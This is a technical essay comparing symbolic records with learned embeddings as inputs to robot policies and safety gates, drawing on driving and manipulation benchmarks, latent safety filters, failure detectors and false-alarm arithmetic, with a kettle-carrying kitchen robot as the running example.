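### The data-processing inequality

Information theory has a general result about such losses. Let X be the camera image, R the record that the software computes from it, and A the right action. The mutual information I(A; X) measures how much knowing X reduces the uncertainty about A. Its unit is the bit, the amount of information in the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the software computes R from X and nothing else, the data-processing inequality states that:

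```
I(A; R) ≤ I(A; X)
```

A record computed from an image can't hold more information about the right action than the image does. Suppose the right carrying speed depends only on whether the kettle is cold or boiling, the two are equally likely, and the image always shows which it is. The image then holds one bit of information about the right speed, which is lost if the record has no predicate for heat. A heat detector that is wrong 10% of the time would put about 0.53 bits into the record, and one wrong 2% of the time would put in about 0.86.

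Embeddings have the same upper limit because a network computes them from the same image. They usually lose less information because they are much larger and don't need a vocabulary chosen in advance. But if the network produces the same numbers for a steaming kettle and a cold one, the embedding has lost that distinction as completely as the text has.

The limit applies only when the record is derived from the current image alone. A robot that remembers switching the kettle on two minutes ago, or that has a thermal sensor, can record hot(kettle) even when the image shows no steam. The inequality also doesn't measure how well a policy uses the information it receives. After limited training, a policy may do better with a short record than with an image that contains more information.

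### When a record loses nothing that matters

A record can omit almost everything in the image without making the decision any worse. Write R(x) for the record of image x, and a*(x) for the best action given that image, assuming there is only one. Nothing that matters for the decision is lost if, for every pair of images x and x′:

```
R(x) = R(x′)  implies  a*(x) = a*(x′)
```

Situations with the same record must call for the same action. The record can omit the pattern on the tablecloth, because the pattern shouldn't change what the robot does. The two roads that Ullrich and colleagues described violate this condition if the record contains only free space, because they have similar records but different safe speeds.

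Whether the condition holds depends on what the robot can do. If the arm has only one carrying speed, it doesn't need hot(kettle) to choose a speed. Once an engineer adds a faster speed, a record without hot(kettle) becomes inadequate, although nothing in the kitchen has changed.

Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez reached a similar conclusion about planning, most fully in *From Skills to Symbols* (2018). They started with a robot's skills, such as grasping an object or opening a door, and asked which symbols a planner needs to work out whether a sequence of skills will succeed. It needs, roughly, symbols for the states in which each skill can start and the states it leads to. According to an earlier version of the result, summarised in *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015), the skills determine the representation, and new high-level skills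 require a new one. No single vocabulary can therefore suit every kitchen robot, and an engineer who adds Pour(kettle, mug) must reconsider which differences matter.

*Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (2019) applies this procedure to skills that a robot learned by discovering its own goals. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) works in the opposite direction, starting with known predicates, such as HandEmpty(robot), and learning skills that produce particular effects, such as Grasped(robot, stick).

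A planner that only predicts success doesn't need the predicate hot(kettle), because a robot can carry a boiling kettle the same way as a cold one. The predicate becomes necessary when the designer also counts the harm from a spill.

### What a predicate for heat is worth

Suppose carrying a boiling kettle fast has an average penalty of 10 because it might spill, and carrying a cold kettle slowly has a penalty of 1 because it wastes time. The other two combinations have no penalty. The kettle is again equally likely to be cold or boiling.

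A robot without a predicate for heat should always go slowly. It wastes time on half of its trips, which costs 0.5 on average. If the robot obeys a heat detector that is wrong with probability e, whether the kettle is cold or boiling, its average cost is:

```
0.5 × e × 10  +  0.5 × e × 1  =  5.5 × e
```

| How the robot chooses its speed | Average cost per trip |
|---|---|
| Always fast | 5 |
| Always slow | 0.5 |
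| Obeys a detector with 10% error | 0.55 |
| Obeys a detector with 2% error | 0.11 |

Following the detector is better than always going slowly only if its error rate is below 1 in 11, or about 9.1%. The detector with a 10% error rate supplies more than half a bit of information but doesn't improve this decision. After a "cold" reading, there is still a 10% chance that the kettle is boiling, so the average loss is 1 for going fast and 0.9 for going slowly. The robot should therefore go slowly whatever the reading.

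The more serious the accident, the more reliable the detector must be. If a fast trip with a boiling kettle carried a penalty of 1,000, the detector's error rate would have to be below about 0.1% before the robot should rely on it to speed up. But this assumes the robot would otherwise be careful. If nobody had thought about heat and the robot always went fast, even the detector with a 10% error rate would reduce the average penalty from 5 to 0.55.

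The record can also lose information by storing a label without the detector's confidence. Suppose the detector has a clear view on half of the trips and is wrong on 2% of them, while on the other half the light is dim and it is wrong on 18%. Its overall error rate is still 10%. If the record includes the confidence, the robot can act on the label when the view is clear, for an expected loss of 0.11, and always go slowly when the light is dim, for a loss of 0.5. The average is about 0.31, compared with 0.5 for the best the robot can do with the label alone.

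A label could give the same result if the software recorded "cold" only when the chance of boiling was below 1 in 11. But this threshold suits only these penalties. When no child is at home and the penalty for a fast trip with a boiling kettle is 2 instead of 10, the robot should go fast whenever the chance of boiling is below 1 in 3. A stored probability works in both cases if the detector's confidence matches how often it is right.

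### Labelled images as an aid to learning

Maps that a network computes from an image add no information about the scene, but they can still improve a policy. In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) trained networks in two video games to drive through a city, ride a dirt bike along a trail and fight opponents in a maze. Some networks received only the image, while others also received maps of each pixel's object class, distance, motion and, in the driving game, surface colour. Perfect maps from the game software roughly doubled the success rate in the city and on the trail, and increased the number of opponents defeated by more than 20%.

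Perfect maps may contain information the image lacks, so Zhou and colleagues also tried maps that another network predicted from the image. These still improved performance significantly on all three tasks. A control network had the same structure but no labelled maps to learn from. On the two riding and driving tasks, it needed about ten times as much training data to match the network with predicted maps. On city routes included in the training data, all versions succeeded 97% to 100% of the time, so the maps mainly helped with unfamiliar streets.

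All of these networks kept the image as an input, so the experiment doesn't measure what a robot loses when a record replaces the image. The maps were far more detailed than a list of predicates, with a value for every pixel. The control network never received the labels, so the benefit may have come from the additional training signal rather than from having maps as an input.

### Planners that all receive a perfect record

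In 2023, a comparison on the nuPlan driving benchmark seemed to favour written rules over learning. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested planners in 1,118 simulated scenarios based on recordings of real driving. Their simplest rule-based planner was a car-following formula that was already more than twenty years old:

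```
acceleration = a × (1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²)
```

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and s* the safety margin, while a and δ are constants that engineers choose. Once the software has picked a lane, the formula needs only two measurements, the speed and the gap. A stronger planner, PDM-Closed, runs the formula at five target speeds and three positions across the lane. It simulates the resulting 15 paths, assuming everyone else keeps the same speed and direction, and picks the best-scoring one.

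| Planner | Type | Score when other cars react | Score when other cars replay the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92 | 93 |
| Car-following formula | rules | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN | learned | 72 | 73 |
| GC-PGP | learned | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | learned | 50 | 53 |

Every planner in this comparison received exact positions for all road users and a detailed map, so even the learned ones worked from a perfect structured record. The comparison therefore tests ways of choosing an action and provides little evidence about whether the policy should receive a record or an embedding. PDM-Closed also had an advantage because it chose paths using a formula very similar to the benchmark's score, whereas the learned planners had mostly learned to imitate human drivers. Dauner and colleagues acknowledge that PDM-Closed doesn't change lanes and that they didn't test any of the planners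 in unseen towns or new types of scenario.

### Driving without a list of objects

Learned systems have overtaken PDM-Closed on NAVSIM, a later benchmark made from a subset of the same recordings. The NAVSIM score, from 0 to 100, combines collisions, near misses, staying on the road, comfort and progress. PDM-Closed scores 89.1 with perfect information about the scene, while DrivoR, a learned system, scores 93.7 using cameras (Kirby, Boulch and colleagues, *Driving on Registers*, 2026). The human driver in the recordings scores 94.8.

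DrivoR compresses the images from four cameras into 64 tokens, 16 for each camera. One network uses these tokens to propose 64 paths, and another predicts six sub-scores for each path, including one for whether it leads to a collision. The car follows the path with the best combined score. No part of the system produces a list of vehicles or pedestrians.

Kirby and colleagues also measured how this compression affects performance. On validation data, the system scored 90.2 with about 16,000 tokens, 90.0 with 64, and 89.7 with only 20. On this benchmark, compression therefore barely lowers the score, even though it discards most of the numbers. But training determines what the tokens keep. The tokens for the front camera respond to different things, such as traffic lights and the vehicle ahead, while most of those for the back camera are nearly identical. This probably does little harm in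 ordinary traffic, but we can't tell from the average score whether the tokens would capture an ambulance approaching from behind.

UniAD, a 2023 system with separate modules for detecting objects, tracking them and mapping the road, scores 83.4, about ten points below DrivoR. The gap may not come from the separate modules, because the two systems also use different image networks. *ConDenseDrive* (2026) lists ResNet-50 for UniAD and a small version of DINOv2 for DrivoR. Starting weights alone can make a larger difference than the whole gap. DrivoR scored 70.1 when its image network started from random weights and 90.0 when it started from DINOv2's pretrained weights.

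DrivoR also uses named structure. During training, its scoring network learns to imitate a program that calculates the six sub-scores. This program needs another vehicle's position to determine whether a path would hit it. DrivoR therefore learns from object positions indirectly, without having to output them. When Kirby and colleagues trained the network to predict only the combined score, the result fell from 90.0 to 88.2. The cameras and the rest of the design stayed the same, so the comparison is fairly clean. It suggests that dividing a judgement into named parts can help a network learn it.

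The same pattern appears in *Learning to Drive in a Day* (November 2026), the research group KE:SAI's open recipe for training a driving system. The network first learns to draw boxes around objects and to label regions in a view from above. A planner then learns to drive from the network's 64 tokens. The system has 68 million parameters and learned from about 1,800 hours of public driving data. KE:SAI reports that one set of weights performs about as well on six benchmarks as the best published systems trained only to imitate human driving.

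In one simulator, it also did better than Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which write a rationale before they drive. Alpamayo 1 learned from 80,000 hours of Nvidia's own data, and the systems differ in design as well as training, so this result doesn't show that learning boxes is better than writing rationales.

The recipe also addresses a way readable inputs can make driving worse. The planner can receive the car's speed and up to three target points on the intended route. Both are accurate and easy to interpret, so a network can learn to use them as shortcuts. Because speed usually changes little from one moment to the next, the network can learn to hold the same speed and then brake too late when the car ahead slows down. It can also learn to steer towards a target point off the road.

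KE:SAI therefore withholds the speed during the first stage of training and the target points during the first two. In the last stage, it removes each point with a probability of 91%, so about three-quarters of the training examples contain no points. In the kitchen, a policy might similarly rely on at(kettle, adult) and move towards the adult without paying enough attention to the child in between.

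Researchers can also impose some structure without a vocabulary. In *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025) trained a driving network so that its internal features each responded to a different small region of the image. They report fewer traffic violations in the CARLA simulator than leading systems. The features show which regions influenced the car, but not whether the network took a region to be a child or a bin. The network may also have committed fewer violations because it had to use more varied features, whether or not anyone could interpret them.

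### Replacing the picture with labels

The most direct evidence on what labels leave out comes from robot arms. In *SIR*, Mattes, Schwab and colleagues (2026) compared images with scene graphs on 24 simulated kitchen tasks, such as closing drawers and turning taps. Their software turned each object in the camera images into a node. In one version, each node contained the object's label and bounding-box coordinates. In another, an embedding of the object's cropped image replaced the label. The label code and the embedding each had 37 numbers, so their size can't explain any difference in results between the two versions.

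| What the policy receives | Average success |
|---|---|
| Camera images | 14.8% |
| Graph with labels and boxes | 11.1% |
| Graph with cropped pictures and boxes | 17.0% |
| The same graph with less relevant objects removed | 19.5% |

The graph with only labels and boxes did worse than the plain images. Replacing the labels with image embeddings raised the success rate by about six percentage points. A label such as "drawer" doesn't specify how far open the drawer is or where its handle is, and a robot pulling the handle needs both. Dividing the scene into objects seems to have helped, but the fixed set of labels was too coarse for controlling an arm.

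SIR, the version that removed less relevant objects, was also much less sensitive to clutter. When Mattes and colleagues added three to nine unfamiliar objects to the scene, the success rate fell from 14.8% to 11.5% with images, but only from 19.5% to 19.2% with SIR. A similar version that had to learn which objects were relevant without hints fell from 18.4% to 15.5%, so a graph alone doesn't guarantee this robustness.

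Several things other than the graph may have contributed to SIR's lead. Its training included hints about which objects mattered for each instruction, while the policy that used images had none. The simulator also supplied perfect outlines of the objects. When a trained detector supplied them instead, two versions of the full graph fell from 16.7% and 15.9% to about 12.4%, below the result for images. Mattes and colleagues had trained the policies on perfect outlines, so training them on the detector's output might recover some of this loss.

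SIR's lead over images was also uneven, with about two-thirds of it coming from three tasks at the sink. On the eight pick-and-place tasks, which most resemble fetching a kettle, the policy succeeded 1.2% of the time with images and 0.1% with SIR. When a simpler network chose the movements, the policy did worse with the full graph and cropped pictures (11.8%) than with images (14.5%), although it still did best with SIR. On CALVIN, another benchmark, the policy completed an average of 1.5 out of five tasks in a row with images and 1.2 to 1.4 with the graph versions.

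The experiments on driving and robot arms are consistent with the view that named categories tend to help when they guide training or supplement the image, but are more likely to hurt when they replace the image and the policy needs details that the names don't convey. The experiments tested only the policy's input, not a gate's.

### Words or learned codes between planner and policy

When a robot uses a language model as its planner and a separate network as its policy, the planner has to send the policy a message. The message can be a sentence such as "pick up the kettle", which people can read, but some movements are hard to put into words. *From LLMs to Actions* (2024) gives the example of describing a dance to a robot step by step. It introduces Latent Codes as Bridges, a system in which the language model passes the policy a learned array of numbers instead of a sentence.

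The researchers tested this system on two simulated benchmarks, one of which involves pushing coloured blocks around a table. On tasks that required reasoning or several steps, it did better than systems that passed sentences, including some that used OpenAI's GPT-4V as the planner.

These systems differed in their training as well as in the message. Because numbers can carry training signals from the policy back to the language model, the researchers could train the two together. In a closely related competing system, they trained the same kind of language model on text alone and then attached it to an existing policy. The advantage may therefore come from joint training rather than from information a sentence couldn't express. The block tasks are also easy to put into words, so they provide little evidence about dancing. Training also penalised codes that differed too much from a numerical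 encoding of the written goal, which kept the code close to the meaning of a sentence.

The language model could still write a sentence such as "I will move the blue cube" before producing the code. But the policy received only the code, so an auditor would have to test whether the sentence matched what the robot did.

A list of points in the image would be a compromise between a sentence and a learned code. It could specify where on the handle the robot should grip, which a sentence rarely does, but not how firmly. To compare the three fairly, researchers would need to pass each between the same two networks after the same amount of training.

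### What the scores mean for rare hazards

The NAVSIM test contains 12,146 scenes, according to *ConDenseDrive*. If a system scored 0 instead of 100 on one of them, its average would fall by 0.008 points, which is too little to notice in scores with one decimal place. A hazard that arises once in 100,000 scenes would probably not appear in the test. Two systems with the same average could therefore differ greatly in how they handle a child who runs out from behind a bus.

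The scores are more informative about common dangers. DrivoR's sub-score for avoiding collisions was 99.0. If a collision loses all the available points for a scene, about 120 scenes had one. Some of these collisions might not happen on a real road, because the other vehicles in the test don't react to the car. Even so, 120 is far too many to support any claim about accidents that should happen once in a million trips.

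A change that improves a system's average performance can make it worse in unusual situations. When Kirby and colleagues added a second, faster path as a training target for DrivoR, its score on ordinary validation scenes rose from 90.0 to 90.6. On scenes where the car started from a shifted or rotated position, a different score fell from 39.4 to 37.8. There were only seven of these scenes, so this is weak evidence, but the researchers gave a plausible explanation, which was that the unusual positions called for more cautious driving. In another simulator, where the car's movements affect what its cameras see next, DrivoR completed an average of 81% of the route in easy scenarios and 34% in hard ones. This was still better than the other systems they compared.

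A representation that leaves out other road users can still score best on some measures. Dauner and colleagues built a small network whose only inputs were the car's recent movement and the centre line of its route. It predicted the human driver's path better than the other planners they compared, with a score of 86. When it drove in the simulator, it scored only 54 when other cars reacted and 50 when they didn't.

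Mattes and colleagues found a similar problem on a task in which the robot had to close the door of a cabinet or a microwave. SIR's graph almost always kept only the robot's base and gripper and left out the door. The robot still succeeded 65.5% of the time, more often than a version that usually kept the door in its graph. Mattes and colleagues suspect that the doors in the data were in such similar positions that the robot could succeed with a fixed movement, even without the door in its graph. In a kitchen with a different layout, the same omission could make the robot miss the door or hit something else. The omission was easy to find because the graph was readable. When the researchers mapped which parts of the picture influenced the image-based policy, the map covered nearly the whole picture over the course of an attempt, so they learned little from it.

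A better test for a specific hazard would vary only that hazard. For the kitchen robot, engineers could stage a few hundred trips with cold and boiling kettles, and compare how often a policy with the record and a policy with the embedding choose the right speed. This would reveal more about heat than an average over 24 unrelated tasks, though engineers can stage only the hazards they have thought of.

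## How a classifier judges embeddings directly

A gate can also work without a readable record. In this design, a learned classifier receives the camera embedding and the action that the policy proposes, and it outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. The gate blocks the action if the score exceeds a threshold. The simplest such classifier is:

```
score = σ(w · z + v · a + b)        σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))
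block the action if score > τ
```

Here z is the embedding, and a is a short list of numbers describing the action, such as the gripper's direction and speed. The classifier multiplies each entry in z and a by its weight from the lists w and v, then adds the products and a constant b. The function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of −2 gives a score of 0.12, and a total of 1 gives 0.73. With a threshold τ of 0.5, the gate would block only the action that scored 0.73.

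For the kitchen robot's embedding, w contains 262,144 weights. Even so, the formula is too simple for most real hazards because a given movement adds the same amount to the total in every scene. A fast lift would count as much in an empty kitchen as beside a child. Designers can add a small neural network between the inputs and the score so that an action's effect can depend on the scene.

Training sets the weights from labelled examples. The labels can come from a simulator that has the exact position of every object, from the outcome of each run, or from people who watch recordings and can label a picture "unsafe" without explaining why.

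### Hazards that are easier to show than to define

The case for this design is strongest when people can recognise a hazard much more easily than they can define it. Most people can sort videos by whether something spills, but would find it far harder to write down which combinations of grip, tilt and speed lead to a spill. The same goes for a paper bag that is about to tear, or a bystander who is uneasy about how close the robot's arm has come. In the last case the labels depend on who provides them, since someone who works with robots every day may see no unease where a visitor would.

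In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) studied a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles sweets. They point out that even with perfect information about the scene, it would be extremely difficult to write a function that defines failure and a model of how the gripper, soft bag, sweets and table interact.

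The classifier has to recognise when a spill is about to become unavoidable, because by the time sweets have spilled, it is too late to help. If the robot yanks up the bottom of the bag, there is a moment when nothing has fallen out but no movement can prevent the spill.

### How a latent safety filter looks ahead

Nakamura and colleagues call their solution a latent safety filter. "Latent" refers to the embedding, which they call the latent state. The filter has three learned parts. A world model turns camera images into an embedding and predicts how the embedding will change after a given action. A failure classifier, ℓ, gives each embedding a positive number if the scene looks acceptable and a negative one if a failure is visible. A value function, V, estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it does its best to avoid it from now on:

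```
V(z) = min{ ℓ(z),  max over actions a of V(z′) }
```

Here z′ is the embedding that the world model predicts after action a. The maximum picks the safest available action, and the minimum keeps the value from the worst moment along the way. If V(z) is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does.

Suppose the kitchen robot is swinging a full kettle so fast that the water is about to slop over. Nothing has spilled yet, so ℓ is 0.6. If the robot continues, V at the next step is −0.5, and if it brakes, V is −0.2. The value now is min{0.6, −0.2} = −0.2, so the spill is already unavoidable. One step earlier, ℓ was 0.7 and the robot could still slow down and reach a state with a value of 0.5. The value was then min{0.7, 0.5} = 0.5, and the gate should have intervened at that point.

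With thousands of numbers in each embedding, nobody can solve this equation exactly. Nakamura and colleagues trained a network to approximate the solution, using a version that gives slightly less weight to the distant future so that the calculation settles on one answer:

```
V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ ℓ(z),  max over a of V(z′) }
```

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function is trained entirely within the world model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to spill anything more. In use, the filter predicts the embedding that would follow the proposed action. If that embedding's value is above a small margin, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter replaces the action with the safest one it can find, whereas a simple classifier can only block it.

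### What the filter prevented

The first test used a simulated car that had to avoid a round obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The filter worked from images and agreed with the exact solution on 97.6% of states. It steered the car to safety from 240 of 250 difficult starting points, compared with 246 for a similar learned filter that received the car's true position.

The second task was to lift a green block from between two red ones in simulation. The robot could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recorded failure, the red blocks had fallen by step 28, and the value function had already turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip. The comparison covered 50 runs for each method:

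| Filter | Lifted the block safely | Knocked over a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Earlier learned risk estimate, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Earlier learned risk estimate, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

This experiment still included a written definition of "fallen". The simulator labelled a red block as fallen when it came within 1 radian (about 57 degrees) of lying flat, a threshold that an engineer had to choose.

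For the Skittles, the researchers labelled the images by hand. They recorded 1,300 runs, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were pick-ups without a spill and 150 were pick-ups with one. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations in which they had sealed the bag from the inside, so that lifting it from the wrong end spilled nothing. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it, and three of those 4 spills were a single sweet. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

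These results are encouraging, but the samples are small. Even with the filter, one run in five knocked over a block. That failure rate would be far too high if the robot could knock over something like a child's cup of tea.

*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) returned to the Skittles task to make the filter's interventions smoother. The original filter switches abruptly between the policy's action and its own. In the newer tests, this switching kept the bag low but allowed very little movement along the table. One alternative evaluates thousands of candidate actions in 10 milliseconds, so the filter has many options besides stopping the arm.

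### When the world model is wrong

The filter depends on the world model's predictions. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data from a car that only drove straight or turned left. As a result, the filter wrongly treated a state as unsafe if the car could escape only by turning right, which made the car too cautious.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a more dangerous case. A simulated car drove towards a forbidden region that was missing from the training data. The world model predicted that the car would jump out of the region to a safe place, so the filter did not flag driving in as unsafe.

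Their solution, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next embedding and measures how much they disagree, which gives an uncertainty u. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the situation is probably just noisy. If each predicts something different, the training data probably contained little like it. UNISafe treats high disagreement as a failure in its own right by replacing ℓ(z) with:

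```
min{ ℓ(z),  κ × (u_max − u) }
```

The constant κ is positive, so the second term is negative when u exceeds the limit u_max. The value function therefore steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

The choice of limit strongly affects how many unsafe states UNISafe recognises. In one test with the car, it recognised 95% of them even though the training data contained no failures. Raising the limit by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

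Seo and colleagues set the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calculates it from held-out recordings. This limits how often the filter wrongly flags familiar situations as unfamiliar, provided those situations come from the same source as the recordings. It doesn't limit how often the filter misses a hazard. The researchers also warn that a prediction can be wrong in a familiar situation.

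They compared several filters on 1,000 random starts of a simulated task, in which the robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one:

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions the filter replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Original latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
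| UNISafe variant that also counts noise | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut the failure rate by a third compared with the original filter but replaced five times as many actions. In a Jenga test on a real arm, the researchers replayed 50 recorded sequences that had brought down the tower. UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the original filter.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts how cautious the filter is while the robot is working. The software compares each embedding the world model predicted with the one later computed from the camera image. If recent predictions have been poor, it checks a wider range of possible embeddings and acts on the worst value among them. This could help with a kettle that is heavier than any in the training data, as long as the first errors appear before the water spills.

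*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) sorts safety claims into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. Under this classification, the limit on false flags in UNISafe is statistical evidence and the reductions in spills are empirical evidence. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter has no formal guarantee, because the world model, classifier and value function can each be wrong.

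### Predicting failure from the policy's own numbers

A vision-language-action model already computes an embedding at every step, and a classifier can read it at almost no extra cost. *SAFE* (2025) takes the numbers from the model's last layer and passes them through a small network, g. One version adds up the results over time:

```
score at step t = σ(g(e₁)) + σ(g(e₂)) + ... + σ(g(e_t))
```

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the total can only rise. A run that adds 0.1 at every step reaches 2 after twenty steps, and one that adds 0.6 reaches 12. The software raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold that changes during the run. The training labels record only whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to mark when a run went wrong.

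The researchers wanted a detector that works on tasks it was not trained on. The embeddings of one model suggested this was possible, because failing runs from different tasks ended up in the same region. When the robot dropped a pot, for example, the embedding moved into that region. Across four simulated test set-ups, the detector scored a failed run on an unseen task higher than a successful one 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best competing method reached 74%, though some slower methods did slightly better on individual set-ups. The detector took less than a millisecond.

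SAFE also uses conformal prediction, calibrated on successful runs. This limits the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm, but not the share of failures that are missed. The calibration runs came from the training tasks, so the limit isn't guaranteed to hold on new tasks.

The labels are a more basic problem for safety. If the kitchen robot carries a boiling kettle past the child and delivers it, the run counts as a success, so a detector trained on such labels would learn to treat the delivery as normal.

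Two later systems extend the idea. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) needs no examples of failure and combines two detectors that tend to catch different problems. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) also predicts the type of failure, but less reliably when the alarm comes early. At the first alarm, its top prediction was correct 41% of the time on familiar tasks and 27% on unseen ones, and the correct type was among its top three predictions 76% and 66% of the time. At the true onset of the failure, a version of the method identified the type correctly 55% of the time on familiar tasks and 40% on unseen ones.

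### Recognising hazards in text, images and video

A designer could ask a large vision-language model whether a scene is dangerous, rather than train a classifier from scratch. Such models have learned a lot about accidents from text, but a gate would need them to apply that knowledge to camera images.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested this with ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark based partly on injury reports from American hospitals. It contains 319 written scenarios, 287 computer-generated videos, and 164 images that are each paired with a limit on what the robot may do. Five people labelled each written scenario and each video.

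When scenarios were described in text, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury from four options 92.3% of the time on average. They were less accurate on video, with a gap of 40% for GPT-5, 27% for Claude Opus 4.1, and less for Gemini. The videos showed different scenarios from the texts, so part of the gap may come from harder cases or flaws in the generated footage. A fair comparison would present the same scenarios in both forms.

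The images tested whether a model could apply a rule to what it saw. A typical instruction gave the robot's weight limit and asked the model to point to objects the robot could safely pick up. The models pointed to a forbidden object in 39% to 75% of cases. They also had difficulty judging when to intervene. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average when it estimated the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury, enough time for a child walking at 1 metre per second to move 75 centimetres.

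These models date from September 2025, so newer ones may do considerably better. The smaller, faster models that could run on a robot generally scored lower than the large ones.

Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics version of Gemini on 200 more images, teaching it to list every object in the picture and mark each one as allowed or forbidden before answering. Together with a penalty for pointing at forbidden objects, this gave the lowest violation rate of any model they tested, and the model's written reasoning became about half as long. The experiment didn't separate the effect of the list, which is a small structured record, from that of the penalty, but it suggests that naming the objects can help a model judge a picture.

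Newer work calls for tests closer to a robot's real situation. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) criticises benchmarks that only check whether a model accepts or refuses a task, since a robot may need to respond in other ways. *From bits to atoms* (2026) adds that a robot's actions change what it encounters next, which a fixed set of questions can't capture.

### Rare accidents, incidental cues and new encoders

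The Skittles filter learned from 150 deliberate spills, but engineers can't deliberately scald children to collect training examples. A robot that scalds someone once in a million deliveries would need about 150 million deliveries to produce 150 examples. Engineers can stage scenes with a doll and cold water, or label near misses, but then the classifier learns about dolls and near misses rather than actual scalds. Even ordinary failures can be too rare to study. SAFE dropped one task, picking up a drink can, because the robot succeeded 98% of the time.

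A classifier trained on staged examples may also learn to rely on incidental features. If the doll wears a red jumper in every dangerous scene, the classifier can score perfectly on its training data by detecting red jumpers, but it would then miss a child in blue. Nakamura and colleagues checked for one version of this problem with a filter they had trained only on red Skittles bags on a wooden table. The filter still prevented spills when they used green and purple bags or covered the table with a black cloth.

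The filter failed when the sweets were switched to M&M's, which come in a stiffer bag. Both the classic and peanut varieties spilled, though with the classic variety the filter started to intervene, too late. The change in stiffness is a distribution shift that is barely visible in the camera images. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image network treated the new bag as similar to the old one, while the world model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves. If so, the ability to generalise that had helped with a new colour did harm when the material changed.

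Replacing the encoder, the network that produces the embedding, causes a different kind of failure. For example, a classifier might compute 2 × first − 1 × second from an embedding of two numbers. A scene with a child gives (3, 1), for a total of 5 and a score of 0.99. An empty kitchen gives (1, 3), for a total of −1 and a score of 0.27. If engineers retrain the encoder and it happens to output the same two numbers in the opposite order, the embedding contains as much information as before, but the same classifier now gives the child 0.27 and the empty kitchen 0.99.

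A real retraining changes thousands of numbers in less tidy ways. The old classifier will still accept the new embedding because the array is the same size, so the software may not report an error. Engineers therefore need to retrain the classifier, choose the threshold again and repeat the tests, which they can do only if they have kept the original images. A detector like SAFE uses the policy's own last layer as its input, so every update to the policy also changes the encoder.

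### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that one decision in 1,000 is truly hazardous, and that a classifier detects 95% of hazards and gives a false alarm on 5% of safe decisions. Over 100,000 decisions, the numbers are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
| Total | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms (1.9%) are real. A household robot that makes 200 such decisions a day would stop unnecessarily about ten times a day and correctly about once every five days. Its owners would probably start to override it. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.095%.

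This problem can be hard to see in published results because hazards are common in the test data. In the first car experiment by Nakamura and colleagues, 22% of the states were unsafe. The filter caught 98.6% of them and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the safe ones, so 91% of its alarms were correct. If only one state in 1,000 were unsafe and both rates stayed the same, 3.5% of its alarms would be correct. That estimate may be too low, since many of the false alarms could lie close to the boundary of the unsafe region, where a robot in ordinary use might rarely go. Failures were also common in SAFE's real-robot data, which had 30 failed and 30 successful runs of each task. A useful household robot would fail far less often.

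Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards. Designers can instead make false alarms less disruptive, for example by having the robot slow down at a moderate score and stop only at a high one.

### What each kind of gate misses

A rule gate has some of the same problems, because the network that supplies near(child, table) can also encounter unfamiliar scenes and give false alarms. But engineers can replace that network without changing the rule.

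The two gates differ more clearly in what they miss. A rule gate without a predicate for cords can't block a movement that would catch the kettle's cord on a chair. A classifier trained on many kinds of spill might block it, even if nobody had thought of cords, as long as the training examples included something similar and the embedding encodes the cord.

When the classifier is wrong, however, the log might contain only this:

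```
14:02:07.5 gate, classifier 12   risk 0.12, threshold 0.50, allowed
```

An auditor could see from the structured record that hot(kettle) was missing, but can't identify a missing fact from this line. The cause could even be that the training data contained no boiling kettles.

An engineer can read a rule gate's vocabulary before an accident and notice that it has no word for cords. A classifier's weights contain no such list, so the engineer has to look for gaps by testing one scene after another.

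## Systems that pass embeddings and keep a readable structure beside them

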